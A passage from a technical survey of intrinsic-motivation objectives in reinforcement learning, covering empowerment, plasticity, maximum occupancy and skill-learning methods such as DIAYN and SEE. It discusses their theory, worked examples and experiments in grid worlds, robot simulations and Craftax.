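In another test, agents had to move a simulated four-legged robot at a given velocity, so the "goal" was a speed and direction. Contrastive agents learned to fall in the commanded direction, which briefly produces roughly the right velocity. Their episodes lasted 32 to 41 steps, compared with 54 when the agent did nothing and a built-in walking rhythm moved the robot's legs. ChronoSRL stayed close to the commanded velocity for most of the episode, with an error of 0.1 to 0.2 metres per second. An ordinary agent with a hand-written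 reward had an error of 0.07. ChronoSRL could not learn to make a more realistic humanoid walk stably.

### Telling the actor which way to go

An actor normally receives its goal as coordinates, and the straight line to them may pass through a wall. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, keep the contrastive loss unchanged and give the actor the direction and distance to the goal in the critic's representation space, $\psi(g)-\psi(s)$. The actor uses this information, since success in a U-maze fell from 45.8% to 0.2% when they reversed the direction.

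While collecting data, their full method also sends the agent to waypoints, which are states it has visited before and which the critic scores as similar to the goal. These results show success rate and time near the goal, out of 1,000 steps:

| Task | Contrastive | Direction only | Direction and waypoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| PusherEasy | 4.4% / 26 | 74.2% / 296 | 55.4% / 298 |
| PusherHard | 28.8% / 126 | 69.0% / 247 | 47.7% / 281 |
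| Ant U-Maze | 40.8% / 261 | 46.2% / 270 | 55.0% / 238 |
| AntPush | 45.6% / 143 | 19.5% / 65 | 42.7% / 182 |
| AntSoccer | 22.6% / 76 | 21.4% / 72 | 12.9% / 42 |

The full method beat ordinary contrastive learning on seven of nine tasks in how often it reached the goal, and on seven of nine in how much time it spent there. In Ant U-Maze it reached the goal more often but spent less time there, and the opposite was true in AntPush. The differences on these two tasks are small compared with the variation between seeds, except for the higher success rate in Ant U-Maze.

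PusherHard, in which an arm pushes a cylinder to a target, is a clearer case. Agents without waypoints reached the goal more often, but agents with waypoints stayed there longer. After first arriving, they spent 66% of the remaining steps in the goal region, compared with 39% for agents without waypoints. Swaminathan and colleagues attribute this to practice. The program keeps each waypoint for 25 steps, so an agent that arrives early holds its position for the rest of that time, and relabelling turns this into training data. Requiring *k* steps at the goal has a similar effect, but through the objective rather than the data.

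The same waypoints lowered performance in AntSoccer, where the ant has to move a ball to a target. Directing the agent straight to the final goal recovered nearly all of the lost performance. Adding states from successful attempts to the pool of waypoints did not help, even though the critic often selected them, because the agent still couldn't move the ball usefully.

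## Empowerment as a measure of control

Goal-reaching methods need someone to supply a goal. Without one, an agent can instead maximise its empowerment, which is its control over what it will observe later. In *Empowerment* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv wanted one measure that would cover cases as different as the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's social rank and the money in a person's bank account, where an increase gives the organism more options.

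Their definition treats acting as a way of sending a message. Suppose the agent has to send a message to its future self using only its next *n* actions, and then has to read the message off its sensors. Information theorists call the link between a sender's input and a receiver's output a channel, and the most information that can get through it is the channel's capacity. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from the agent's actions to its later observation:

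$$\mathcal{E}_n(s)=\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,O_n\mid s).$$

Here *s* is the current state, $O_n$ is the observation after *n* steps, and the maximum is taken over every way of choosing the actions, including random ones. Empowerment therefore depends on the environment and on the agent's body and sensors, but not on what the agent goes on to do.

### Counting cells on a grid

Take a grid of five by five cells. At each step the agent can move up, down, left or right or stay where it is, and its sensor reports which cell it is in. Every action works as intended, so anyone who knows the actions also knows the final cell, and $H(O_n\mid A_1,\dots,A_n)$ is zero. The mutual information is then just the entropy of the final cell, which is highest when all the reachable cells are equally likely. Empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of cells the agent can reach:

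| Steps ahead | From a corner | From the centre |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 cells, 1.58 bits | 5 cells, 2.32 bits |
| 2 | 6 cells, 2.58 bits | 13 cells, 3.70 bits |
| 4 | 15 cells, 3.91 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits |
| 8 | 25 cells, 4.64 bits | 25 cells, 4.64 bits |

An agent that maximises empowerment over one, two or four steps will leave the corner for the centre. Over eight steps it gains no empowerment by moving, because it can reach the whole grid from anywhere. The designer has to choose a horizon that suits the environment.

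Empowerment depends just as much on the choice of sensors. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, a companion paper, Klyubin and colleagues calculated an agent's empowerment over five steps on an infinite grid. Without a box on the grid, the agent could reach 61 cells from any position, which gave it 5.93 bits of empowerment. A box that couldn't be moved blocked some paths and lowered empowerment nearby to as little as 5.86 bits. A box that the agent could push raised it to as much as 7.79 bits, because the agent could reach about 220 combinations of agent and box positions. But when the sensor didn't detect the box's position, empowerment with the pushable box was 5.93 bits everywhere, the same as without a box.

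### Many actions, no control

Having many actions doesn't guarantee control. Klyubin and colleagues point out that an agent with a hundred actions has no empowerment if every action leads to the same observation.

Noise can have the same effect. Suppose the centre of the grid is so slippery that the agent ends up in one of the five nearest cells at random, whatever it does. It can still reach five cells, but knowing the action doesn't help to predict the cell, so its one-step empowerment is zero. If the agent slips like this only half the time, each action has a 60% chance of leading to the intended cell and a 10% chance of leading to each of the others. Empowerment is then 0.55 bits, about a quarter of the 2.32 bits it would be without slipping.

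When actions have noisy outcomes, choosing every action equally often doesn't always send the most information. Researchers usually find the best probabilities with the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. It starts with equal probabilities, calculates how much each action's distribution of outcomes differs from the average distribution across all actions, makes the more distinctive actions more likely, and repeats until the probabilities settle.

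Other agents can be a source of noise too. In *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise*, simulated agents lost empowerment when they interacted with another agent whose behaviour they couldn't predict. Maximising empowerment made them avoid collisions without being told to.

Control also need not be useful. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of an animal that lives in total darkness but can produce a flash that its eyes detect. Selecting for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the ability to flash, whether or not flashing helped the animal.

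### Potential and effective empowerment

A hiker on a mountain peak with four trails, each leading to a different valley, has a lot of control and exercises it by picking a trail and walking down. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to separate two quantities that researchers often confuse. Potential empowerment is the control the hiker could exercise from the peak, while effective empowerment is the control that a particular set of skills actually exercises from there.

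To define them, Ji and colleagues change the 2005 formula in two ways. They replace fixed sequences of actions with skills, which can react to what happens on the way, and they replace the observation after exactly *n* steps with a future state $S_+$ drawn according to its occupancy. If *Z* is the input that selects a skill and π is the policy that carries it out, then

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi,s)=I^{\pi}(Z;S_+\mid s),\qquad \mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s)=\max_{\pi}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{eff}}(\pi,s).$$

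Suppose the hiker picks one of four skills at random, and only the final valley counts as the outcome. If each skill follows a trail to a different valley, the valley identifies the skill, and effective empowerment is 2 bits. If all four skills follow the same trail, effective empowerment is zero. The potential empowerment of the peak is 2 bits in both cases, because four distinct skills are possible from there even if this hiker hasn't learned them.

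Potential empowerment is a score for states, because it is calculated with the best possible skills for each state and so depends only on the state. An agent that uses it as a reward will climb to the peak and stay there. Effective empowerment compares sets of skills from a given state, so an agent that maximises it learns four ways down from the peak.

The skills that define potential empowerment therefore poorly predict what an agent that maximises it will do. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a review also titled *Empowerment*, note that such an agent only calculates how it could affect the world. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) makes the same distinction for people, using the best policy in the formula to score a state, not to predict what a person will do.

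Ji and colleagues define effective empowerment with skills picked uniformly at random. They prove that picking uniformly does not reduce the information if the skill input can take a continuous range of values, because the policy can assign a larger part of the range to a skill that should be used more often. With a fixed list of skills, it can reduce the information slightly. In their example with two skills, the best probabilities are 60% and 40%, and using equal probabilities lowers the information from 0.322 to 0.311 bits.

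### The radius of the reachable futures

On the dry grid, empowerment counts reachable cells. Ji and colleagues prove a version of this that also holds with noise and in continuous spaces. Every policy that starts from *s* produces some occupancy, a distribution over future states. Call the set of all these distributions $\mathcal{P}(s)$. Then

$$\mathcal{E}_{\text{pot}}(s)=\min_{q}\;\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s)}D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q).$$

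The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\Vert\,q)$, measures how much more surprised someone will be, on average, if they expect the distribution *q* and the truth is *p*. The formula describes a guessing game in which a friend predicts where the hiker will end up, and the hiker then picks the route that makes the prediction worst. If the friend rules out a valley, the hiker can go there and the surprise is infinite. The friend's safest prediction gives each valley a probability of one quarter, and every trail is then 2 bits away from it. This prediction is the centre of the set of reachable futures, and its distance to the farthest of them is the radius.

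The theorem also shows that each of the best skills lies at a corner of the set, exactly one radius from the centre. A hiker who chooses between two trails by tossing a coin produces a distribution only 1 bit from the friend's prediction, which is less than the radius, so this would be a wasted skill.

Researchers had long suspected that highly empowered states are "central" in some sense. In the 10-by-10 maze of Klyubin and colleagues, empowerment was higher in cells with short average paths to all the others. Ji and colleagues present their theorem as a proof of the connection. It shows that a more empowered state has a wider set of futures, but the centre in the theorem is a distribution over future states, not a place. The evidence that agents end up somewhere central in the ordinary sense comes from small grids.

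In one of these grids, the agent starts in a corridor, and parts of the grid stay closed until it picks up a key. When Ji and colleagues used potential empowerment as the reward, the agent went up the corridor, took the key and then walked to the middle cell. The physical centre scores lower without the key, because the agent has fewer possible futures from there. The agent didn't have to find out what the key was for, although its behaviour looks like planning with a tool. The researchers calculated the empowerment of every state from the known rules of the grid, then used a standard algorithm to learn a route to the highest-scoring states.

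### Doorways

Ji and colleagues also express potential empowerment in terms of how many attempts it takes to reach a future state. Suppose an agent in a doorway between two rooms has one skill for going left and another for going right. The left-hand skill ends in a certain cell of the left room one time in ten, and the right-hand skill never does. An agent that repeats the left-hand skill needs 10 attempts on average to reach that cell, while one that picks a skill at random each time needs 20. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio 20/10 is 1 bit. Potential empowerment is the average of this logarithm over skills and the states they lead to, for the set of skills that maximises this average.

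Ji and colleagues compared two discount factors in an eight-by-eight grid with a dividing wall. With γ = 0.5, the agent looks only a step or two ahead, and both the doorway and the middle of each room scored highly. With γ = 0.95, or about 20 steps, the highest scores were around the doorway. This is intuitive, since the agent's next choice matters most there. They title the equation about attempts as a result about bottlenecks, but it holds for every state and does not single out doorways, so the experiments have to support that part of the claim.

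### Preparing for an unknown reward

If empowered states keep options open, they should be good places to wait for instructions. Salge and colleagues state this as the "AI Empowerment Hypothesis", which holds that empowerment is a motivation independent of any task that produces behaviour useful for a range of goals. They call the evidence inconclusive, although empowerment had done well on problems such as balancing a pole. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

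1. A later task will ask the agent to bring about some outcome, but nobody yet knows which.
2. The more outcomes the agent can reliably bring about, the more likely it is to manage the one the task requires.
3. Empowerment measures how many outcomes the agent can reliably bring about.
4. So the agent should go to a state with high empowerment and wait there for the task.

Salge and colleagues point out an obvious exception. If the task is to sit in the corner of the grid, an agent that keeps maximising empowerment will never do it. The hypothesis is therefore more plausible as advice for preparing for a task than for carrying it out.

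Ji and colleagues prove part of it. In their set-up, the agent learns its skills first. Then someone draws a random reward for every state, and the agent uses whichever skill earns the most. The rewards are independent, average zero, and have a variance equal to the number of states. Let $J(s)$ be the average reward of the best skill. Then

$$J(s)\ge\frac{I(Z;S_+\mid s)}{c\sqrt{2\pi}},\qquad c\approx 0.8,$$

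which works out at about a third of a unit of reward for each bit of effective empowerment. The proof compares one skill with the average of them all. An agent that can choose between two options gains more from the choice when their rewards differ more, and the rewards can differ only if the skills lead to different places. Skills that transmit a lot of information must lead to different places, so the agent is sure to gain something.

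The guarantee is weak when there are many options. If the agent can go straight to either of two target states, the lower bound is 0.34, while the agent earns 0.80 on average. With 25 targets, the bound is 1.6 and the agent earns 9.8 on average. The theorem also compares possible starting states without accounting for the travel needed to reach the better one.

### Two outcomes against three

A lower bound doesn't determine which of two states is better, and Ji and colleagues give an example in which the worse state has higher empowerment. From one state, the agent can reach either of two targets with certainty, so its empowerment is 1 bit. From another, it can aim at any of three targets, but it hits the intended one only 77% of the time and otherwise lands on one of the other two, so its empowerment is 0.57 bits. An agent that maximises empowerment would choose the state with two targets,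 yet the average reward of the best skill is 0.80 there and 0.95 in the state with three.

Part of that difference comes from how the rewards are scaled. Their variance equals the number of targets, so the three-target rewards are more spread out and the best of them tends to be larger. If the rewards in both cases have a variance of 1, the state with two targets earns slightly more, 0.56 compared with 0.55. But a small change restores the counterexample. If the agent hits its target 80% of the time, the state with three targets earns 0.59 and still has only 0.66 bits of empowerment.

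The two measures give different results because they treat noise differently. On the slippery floor, slipping half the time reduced the agent's empowerment by three quarters. It would reduce the benefit of choosing where to go by only half, because the agent still moves where it chose the other half of the time. Empowerment therefore undervalues options that are useful but unreliable.

### Control over things that don't matter

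In continuous spaces, empowerment can grow without limit while the benefit of choosing shrinks to almost nothing. If a robot can place a pin at any of 1,024 spots inside a circle with a radius of 1 millimetre, and its sensors can distinguish the spots, it has about 10 bits of empowerment. A second robot that can only choose which of two rooms to put the pin in has 1 bit. If the later reward changes smoothly with position, by at most 1 unit per metre, the first robot's choice is worth at most 0.002 units, while the second robot's could be worth several units if the rooms are several metres apart. With perfect sensors and a continuous range of spots, the first robot's empowerment would be infinite, but its choice would still be worth at most 0.002 units.

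Ji and colleagues prove this for any radius, however small, but the result depends on the rewards being smooth. If the pin has to go into a hole a tenth of a millimetre wide, the task requires the first robot's precision. Assuming some sensor noise would keep the scores finite, but they would then depend on how small a difference the designer lets the agent perceive.

The bound on adaptation also assumes that rewards are equally likely to vary in every direction, so that no difference between states matters more than any other. In real tasks, some differences matter more. A household robot might be able to stand beside a panel with ten switches, each controlling a different light, or beside a stove with two settings. The panel gives it 10 bits of empowerment and the stove gives it 1, so a robot that maximises empowerment will wait by the panel, even if every later task is about cooking. In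 Ji and colleagues' most extreme example, the agent's empowerment can be as large as one likes, but every possible reward is the same for all of its skills, so having them doesn't help.

These examples weaken different parts of the argument for the hypothesis. When there is noise, the number of bits doesn't quite measure the number of reliable outcomes, and having many outcomes helps only if the differences between them might matter for a task. Someone who knows roughly which tasks are coming could choose sensors that detect only the relevant differences, as when Klyubin and colleagues left the box out of the agent's observations. But the measure then depends on knowledge of the task, which it was supposed not to require.

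### Plasticity, the mirror quantity

Empowerment measures an agent's influence on what it observes. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines plasticity as the influence of what an agent observes on what it does. An agent that repeats the same action whatever it observes has no plasticity.

Directed information measures influence in each direction by counting only the effect of earlier events on later ones. The environment receives actions and returns observations, just as an agent receives observations and returns actions, so the same formulas apply to both. The agent's plasticity therefore equals the environment's empowerment, and the environment's plasticity equals the agent's empowerment. If Alice and Bob play poker, each is the other's environment. A larger pile of chips gives Alice more possible bets, which raises her empowerment and how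 much her bets can influence Bob.

Abel and colleagues also prove that an agent can't maximise both quantities over the same stretch of time. They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a light and a lever. In the leftmost room the lever does nothing and a coin toss controls the light. The lever's influence grows from room to room, and in the rightmost room it controls the light completely. The light can carry only one bit per step, so the more it depends on the lever, the less it can reveal about the coin. A mouse that maximises empowerment stays on the right and never learns anything about the coin, even if the coin's odds are changing. This is another problem for the idea that an empowered agent is ready for anything, since adapting to a new task requires learning from observations.

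Under Abel and colleagues' definition, every agent oddly has zero plasticity in a fully predictable environment such as the five-by-five grid, because its observations could not have been different given its actions. They suggest measuring how observations influence the agent's memory or beliefs instead.

### The maximum occupancy principle

A rival account drops control altogether. According to the maximum occupancy principle, agents try to make their future paths as varied as possible. Kiefer (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, sets out the objective beside empowerment:

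$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(\alpha\,H(A\mid s_t)+\beta\,H(S'\mid s_t,a_t)\big)\right].$$

The first entropy is high when the agent varies its actions, and the second is high when the next state, $S'$, is hard to predict. The weights α and β set their relative importance. An agent that maximises potential empowerment stays where many options are available, but it need not try them, as an occupancy agent does. Noise lowers empowerment, but it raises the occupancy objective when β is positive. An occupancy agent is then drawn to the slippery floor because the next state is unpredictable there, even though the agent has no control over it.

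*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) compared an occupancy agent with an empowerment agent on a five-by-five grid, with β set to zero. Food appeared and disappeared at two opposite corners, each move used energy, and an agent that ran out of energy could no longer move. The occupancy agent roamed the grid and travelled between the two food sources about 13 times per thousand steps. When its energy fell below about half, it headed more directly for food. The empowerment agent went to one source and stayed near it.

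The occupancy agent looks for food because a dead agent has only one action left, so its future has no variety. Kiefer argues that the principle therefore contains a hidden survival constraint, which comes from how the modeller divides the world into actions and states. If a dead agent could still choose among five actions that did nothing, it would get the maximum score for variety under this version of the objective, but its empowerment would be zero.

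The comparison was also uneven. The empowerment agent looked only five steps ahead, and the food sources were eight moves apart, so an agent at one source couldn't take the other into account. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote chose this limit because the calculation goes through every possible sequence of actions, and there are 3,125 sequences for five steps and nearly ten million for ten. The occupancy agent had no such limit, because its objective can be calculated one step at a time.

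## Training agents to maximise empowerment

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, which calculates empowerment exactly, takes time proportional to $N^K S^2$, where *N* is the number of actions, *K* the number of steps ahead and *S* the number of states. On the five-by-five grid, with five actions and five steps, this is about two million operations. If the agent instead sees a picture of 20 by 20 black or white pixels, there are about $10^{120}$ possible pictures, and the calculation is infeasible.

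An agent that seeks states with high empowerment needs to know the empowerment of every state it might visit. The algorithm that computes empowerment requires the probability of each outcome, which a robot in an unfamiliar place doesn't have. It also has to list every possible action sequence, which is impossible when the actions are continuous, as motor torques are.

### Guessing the action from the outcome

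Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the exact calculation with a guessing game. A neural network *q* receives the state before and after a sequence of actions and guesses what the actions were. If the guesses are good, the actions must have left a mark on the outcome. This gives a lower bound on the mutual information:

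$$I(A;S'\mid s)\;\ge\;H(A\mid s)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(A\mid s,S')\big].$$

In the centre of the dry grid, an agent that picks its five actions equally often has an action entropy of 2.32 bits. If the network always gives the true action a probability of 1, the bound is the full 2.32 bits. If it always gives the true action a probability of 0.8, the bound falls by 0.32 bits to 2.00. Training the network to guess better therefore brings the bound closer to the true value. Belikov points out that guessing the action is usually easier than predicting the next state, because few actions could have produced a given move but many states could follow from a given position.

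Mohamed and Rezende trained this system on images, looking five steps ahead. In mazes with at most 400 states, where they could also calculate empowerment exactly, the approximate and exact methods agreed on which places were most empowered. The approximate method also worked in settings with too many states for the exact one. In a maze that was filling with lava, an agent used bricks to wall off a corridor. Another agent ran from a predator. In a pair of rooms with a locked door, the most empowered places were around the key until the agent picked it up, and then near the door.

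Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Empowerment Estimation for Unsupervised Stabilization*, found such bounds unstable in training. Their method, LatentGCE, instead learns a new set of coordinates in which the outcome is roughly a matrix times the action sequence, plus noise. There is a known formula for the capacity of such a channel, so the program doesn't have to search for the best actions. They tested the method mainly on balancing problems. A pendulum has the most empowerment when it points straight up, because a slight push either way then changes its future a great deal.

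### Learning a set of skills

Researchers made faster progress on effective empowerment, the information that a particular set of skills carries into the future. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, introduced DIAYN, which rewards an agent for behaving recognisably. At the start of each episode, the program draws a skill *z* at random, and the policy receives it as an extra input. A second network, the discriminator, looks at each state the agent visits and guesses which skill is running. The reward is

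$$r=\log q(z\mid s)-\log p(z).$$

With six equally likely skills, the agent receives a reward of log 6, or about 1.79, in a state that identifies its skill with certainty. It receives 0 in a state that reveals nothing about the skill, and less than 0 in a state that suggests a different one. The objective also rewards random actions. This spreads the skills out, because a skill that acts randomly has to stay well away from the others to remain recognisable.

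Without a task reward, a simulated half-cheetah trained with DIAYN learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. A simulated ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but never in a straight line. An earlier method learned how often to use each skill as well as the skills themselves, and soon used only a handful of them. DIAYN avoids this by choosing each skill with equal probability.

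However, skills can be recognisable without going far. Four skills that each take one step in a different direction give 2 bits of mutual information between skill and state, the same as four skills that walk to the corners of a large room. *Exploration by Learning Diverse Skills through Successor State Measures* (2024) criticises mutual information as a measure of diversity for this reason. The reward can even discourage exploration. *Explore, Discover and Learn* (2020) shows that an agent gets the most reward in familiar states where its skills are easy to tell apart, and none in states it has never visited, because those states aren't yet associated with any skill.

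Two later methods, METRA (2024) and contrastive successor features (CSF, 2025), changed how the classifier works by representing each skill as a direction. They learn a representation $\phi$ of states and reward the agent when the change from one state to the next, $\phi(s')-\phi(s)$, points along the skill's direction. The agent can keep receiving reward by continuing in the same direction, which produces long, sustained movements. Both methods approximately maximise the information that a single step carries about the skill. CSF trains its classifier with the contrastive loss InfoNCE.

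None of these methods trains an agent to seek empowered states. An ant that always starts in the corner of an arena will learn several ways to leave the corner. The objective does not compare the corner with the centre, so it gives the ant no reason to walk to the centre and wait there. The skills are also a small sample of the possible behaviours. *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that they generally omit at least one policy that would be optimal for some reward.

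### Using skills to measure a state

*Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (2026) explains that skills can still be used to measure empowerment, because a more empowered state allows more distinguishable behaviours. If an agent's skills are easier to tell apart when they start from the centre than from the corner, the centre is probably more empowered.

Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, turned this into a training method called SEE, for "Skills Estimate Empowerment". It trains two policies together. The skill policy carries out skills, and the seeking policy looks for good places to start them. The program repeats this cycle:

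1. The seeking policy controls the agent for the first 100 steps of an episode. The state it reaches is the switch state, $s_0$.
2. The program draws a random skill *z*, and the skill policy carries it out until the episode ends. This phase lasts 300 steps in the robot tasks and up to 900 in the game described below.
3. A classifier, built like the one in CSF, learns to identify the skill from an earlier and a later state.
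4. The skill policy trains on a reward from the classifier, so its skills become easier to tell apart.
5. For each state the seeking policy visits, the program takes eight random skills and averages the total reward they would be expected to earn from there. This average is the seeking policy's reward.

Switching between policies mid-episode lets the skill policy practise in the places the seeking policy tends to go. When Ji and colleagues instead trained both policies from the usual starting state, the skills were still meaningful, but the seeking policy no longer reliably reached the centre of an arena or a set of blocks.

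The classifier scores a skill by how well its direction matches the change since the switch state:

$$f(s_0,s',z)=\frac{z^\top\big(\phi(s')-\phi(s_0)\big)}{0.1}.$$

The skill policy's reward is this score minus λ times the logarithm of the average of $e^{f}$ over many random skills. Suppose there are only four skills, one for each compass direction, and the agent is carrying out "east". If its representation moves 0.2 to the east, the scores are 2 for east, 0 for north and south, and −2 for west. The reward is 2 with λ = 0 and about 1.13 with λ = 1. If the representation moves five times as far, the reward rises to 10 with λ = 0 but only to 1.39 with λ = 1, because an observer could already tell that the skill was "east".

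With λ = 1, the expected reward is a lower bound on empowerment, but it does little to encourage the agent to travel further once its skill is easy to identify. Setting λ to 0 strongly encourages exploration, but the expected reward then no longer estimates empowerment. Ji and colleagues therefore kept λ at 0 for the first 30% of training, raised it steadily to 1 over the next 50%, and left it there.

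Ji and colleagues also prove that alternating between training the classifier and improving the skills can't lower the true mutual information from a fixed starting state. The proof assumes a perfect classifier, and they acknowledge that its assumptions fail for neural networks.

### Wood, tools and zombies

The main test was Craftax-Classic, a fast version of Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game that resembles Minecraft. The scaling experiments of Zheng, Lyle and colleagues used Craftax, a larger game built on the same idea. In Craftax-Classic, the agent chooses among 17 actions, such as moving, collecting, crafting and fighting. It observes 1,345 numbers that describe its possessions, its condition and its immediate surroundings, but not the rest of the map. The game has 22 achievements, from collecting wood to defeating a skeleton, which Ji and colleagues used only for evaluation.

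After a billion steps, agents trained with SEE unlocked 7 to 8 achievements per episode. The best earlier intrinsic method, which Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Temporal Representations for Exploration*, reached about 5.5 in the same number of steps. SEE's billion steps don't include the extra skills that the program runs from copies of the game's switch states to train the classifier, which add 0.9 simulated steps for every counted one. This copying wouldn't be possible with a robot in the real world.

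The total also includes achievements from both phases. In one episode that Ji and colleagues illustrate, the seeking policy collected wood, built a crafting table and made a wooden sword. From that point, different skills made a pickaxe, collected stone, built a furnace, planted a sapling, slept or defeated an enemy. This fits their description that the seeking policy gathers power and the skills use it.

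Agents also fought or dodged zombies and skeletons, and early in training they surrounded themselves with plants and crafting tables to make a kind of house. Staying alive helps an agent maximise empowerment, since a dead agent has no control over anything. But a drive to survive doesn't explain why the agents made tools. Ji and colleagues trained an agent on a reward of 1 for every step until it died, and it learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting.

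### Choosing what the agent should control

The agent received all 1,345 numbers, but the classifier received only the 12 that gave the amounts of each material and tool in the inventory. Ji and colleagues deliberately left out health, hunger and thirst. An agent that could finish at any of eight health levels would have 3 bits of control over its health, but seven of those levels would involve getting hurt or staying hurt.

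This choice probably accounts for part of the result. The inventory holds six kinds of material and six tools, and collecting or making each of them for the first time is one of the 22 achievements. Four more achievements involve placing something, which uses up materials. By rewarding varied inventories, the designers therefore direct the agent towards 16 of the 22 achievements. The agent still has to discover that trees supply wood and that tools require a crafting table, and it is not rewarded for either discovery.

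The robot experiments show the effect of this choice more directly. Ji and colleagues put the ant and a ball in a closed arena and trained it in two ways:

- When the classifier saw all 42 variables, including the ant's joints and position, the seeking policy walked from near a corner to the central region and stayed there. The skills then spread out across the arena.
- When the classifier saw only the ball's two coordinates, the seeking policy walked to the ball, and the skills kicked and dribbled it in different directions.

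The second ant sought control over the ball because only the ball counted towards its empowerment. Its kicking is better evidence of this than its walking, because the ball started at the centre of the arena in the second version, and an ant heading for the centre would have set off in the same direction. The second ant also started much closer to its destination than the first did.

In a third task, from the BuilderBench benchmark, a robot gripper was in a walled area with three cubes, and the classifier received only the cubes' positions. The seeking policy moved the gripper behind the cubes and kept it there, and the skills knocked them in different directions. Ji and colleagues do not report that the agent built anything with the cubes.

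Mohamed and Rezende had hoped to avoid selecting the variables by hand. They argued that an agent that learns from images will take account of every object it can see. That worked in small rooms, where there was only the agent and a few objects to control. The ant has dozens of variables of its own, and control over the ball is a small part of its total control. *Object Empowerment* (Rasheed, 2026) explicitly emphasises objects in an approach to learning tool use.

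Selecting variables is much easier than writing a reward for dribbling a ball, but designers still have to know which parts of the world matter. Some researchers avoid this problem by keeping a task reward and using empowerment only to guide exploration, as Kobayashi (2026) does in *Flexible Empowerment at Reasoning with Extended Best-of-N Sampling*.

### Comparisons with older methods

Ji and colleagues compared SEE with LatentGCE and the method of Mohamed and Rezende on the three robot tasks, and neither of the other two did well. Both left the ant almost motionless when all its variables counted towards empowerment. When the ball was the target, LatentGCE sometimes got the ant to kick it, but into a corner of the arena, where the ant has less control over it. In BuilderBench, both methods disturbed the cubes but did not keep the gripper near them.

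These comparisons probably reflect the difficulty of the tasks more than how good the older methods can be. Mohamed and Rezende published no code, and the public code for LatentGCE lacks the version that learns its own coordinates, so Ji and colleagues had to write much of both methods themselves. When they checked their versions on a pendulum and a ball in a box, LatentGCE correctly identified the upright position and the centre of the box as the most empowered states, but Mohamed and Rezende's 2015 method identified neither. Both methods also plan fixed sequences of actions that can't react to what happens along the way, which is a serious handicap for a walking robot.

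### High scores for tiny movements

In continuous worlds, empowerment can come from differences too small to matter. Ji and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried two versions of the classifier. The first was trained only on skills that began at the state in question, as the definition of empowerment requires, while the second also used pairs of states from the middle of a skill. When all 42 of the ant's variables were included, the first version learned to recognise skills from tiny differences in posture. The estimated information was high, but the seeking policy hardly moved the ant.

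Adding random noise to the classifier's input states reduces this problem, because a skill then has to change the state by more than the noise to be recognisable. Ji and colleagues added noise in all the robot tasks, but the first version still failed on the ant. They therefore used the second version for the robots and the first for Craftax-Classic, where it worked better.

They also tried replacing the classifier's simple formula with a general neural network. In the ball task, the skills then moved the ball through only 280 of the arena's 576 one-metre squares, compared with 539 for the standard method. These variants show how often the estimate and the behaviour came apart:

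| Variant of SEE | Task | Estimated empowerment | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills from the state in question only | Ant, all variables | High | Hardly moves |
| General network as classifier | Ant, all variables | Higher than standard | Ends far from the centre |
| Pairs from the middle of a skill | Craftax-Classic | Collapses | Many achievements |
| λ = 0 throughout | Craftax-Classic | No longer a valid estimate | More than 9 achievements |
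| λ = 1 throughout | Craftax-Classic | Much lower than standard | Far fewer achievements |

Estimates from different variants aren't strictly comparable, since each variant has its own objective. Even so, choosing the variant with the highest estimate would have been a poor choice for the ant. Ji and colleagues chose using measures of the agents' behaviour, such as the distance to the ball, which they had to define separately for each task.

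### Did the behaviour emerge from empowerment?

Ji and colleagues call the crafting, fighting and building emergent. These behaviours are clearly emergent in the sense that the reward has no term for swords, zombies or houses. It is harder to establish whether they came from maximising empowerment.

The main reason for doubt is in the last two rows of the table, where the agent with the most achievements never used a valid estimate of empowerment and the agent that used one throughout did badly. The standard agent falls in between. Halfway through its two-billion-step runs, λ was still only 0.4, but the agent was already unlocking 7 to 8 achievements. Much of its competence may therefore have come from the reward for pushing skills further apart, which resembles empowerment but keeps growing with larger changes after the skills are easy to distinguish. A defender could reasonably reply that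 an agent has to explore before it can find empowered states, so the early reward is just a means of getting there. But if so, the achievement count is weak evidence about empowerment itself.

The robot experiments provide better support. The schedule for λ made little difference to the robots' behaviour, and the empowerment-seeking policies went where the theory predicts, to the middle of an open space or to the objects that counted. The results were consistent across five training runs.

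The evidence for the most striking behaviours in the game is weaker than the evidence for the achievement counts. The counts are averages over five training runs, each tested in 128 new worlds, but Ji and colleagues illustrate fighting and tool use with one run each. For building, they add one selected episode from each of the other four runs. These examples show that agents from every run could build structures of some kind, but not how often they did.

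It is also unclear why the agents build houses. Ji and colleagues describe the houses as a defence against the enemies that appear at night. But placing a table uses up wood, which changes the inventory and makes a skill easy to recognise. An agent might therefore surround itself with tables and plants just to change its inventory, and create a shelter by accident. Researchers could test this by removing the enemies and counting how many houses the agents still build.

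## Curiosity and the search for novelty

An agent that maximises empowerment looks for control, whether or not it has anything left to learn. Curiosity objectives instead reward an agent for encountering what it has not yet seen or cannot predict. The reward at any one place usually shrinks as the agent learns, so it moves on to other places.

### Six rewards in three rooms

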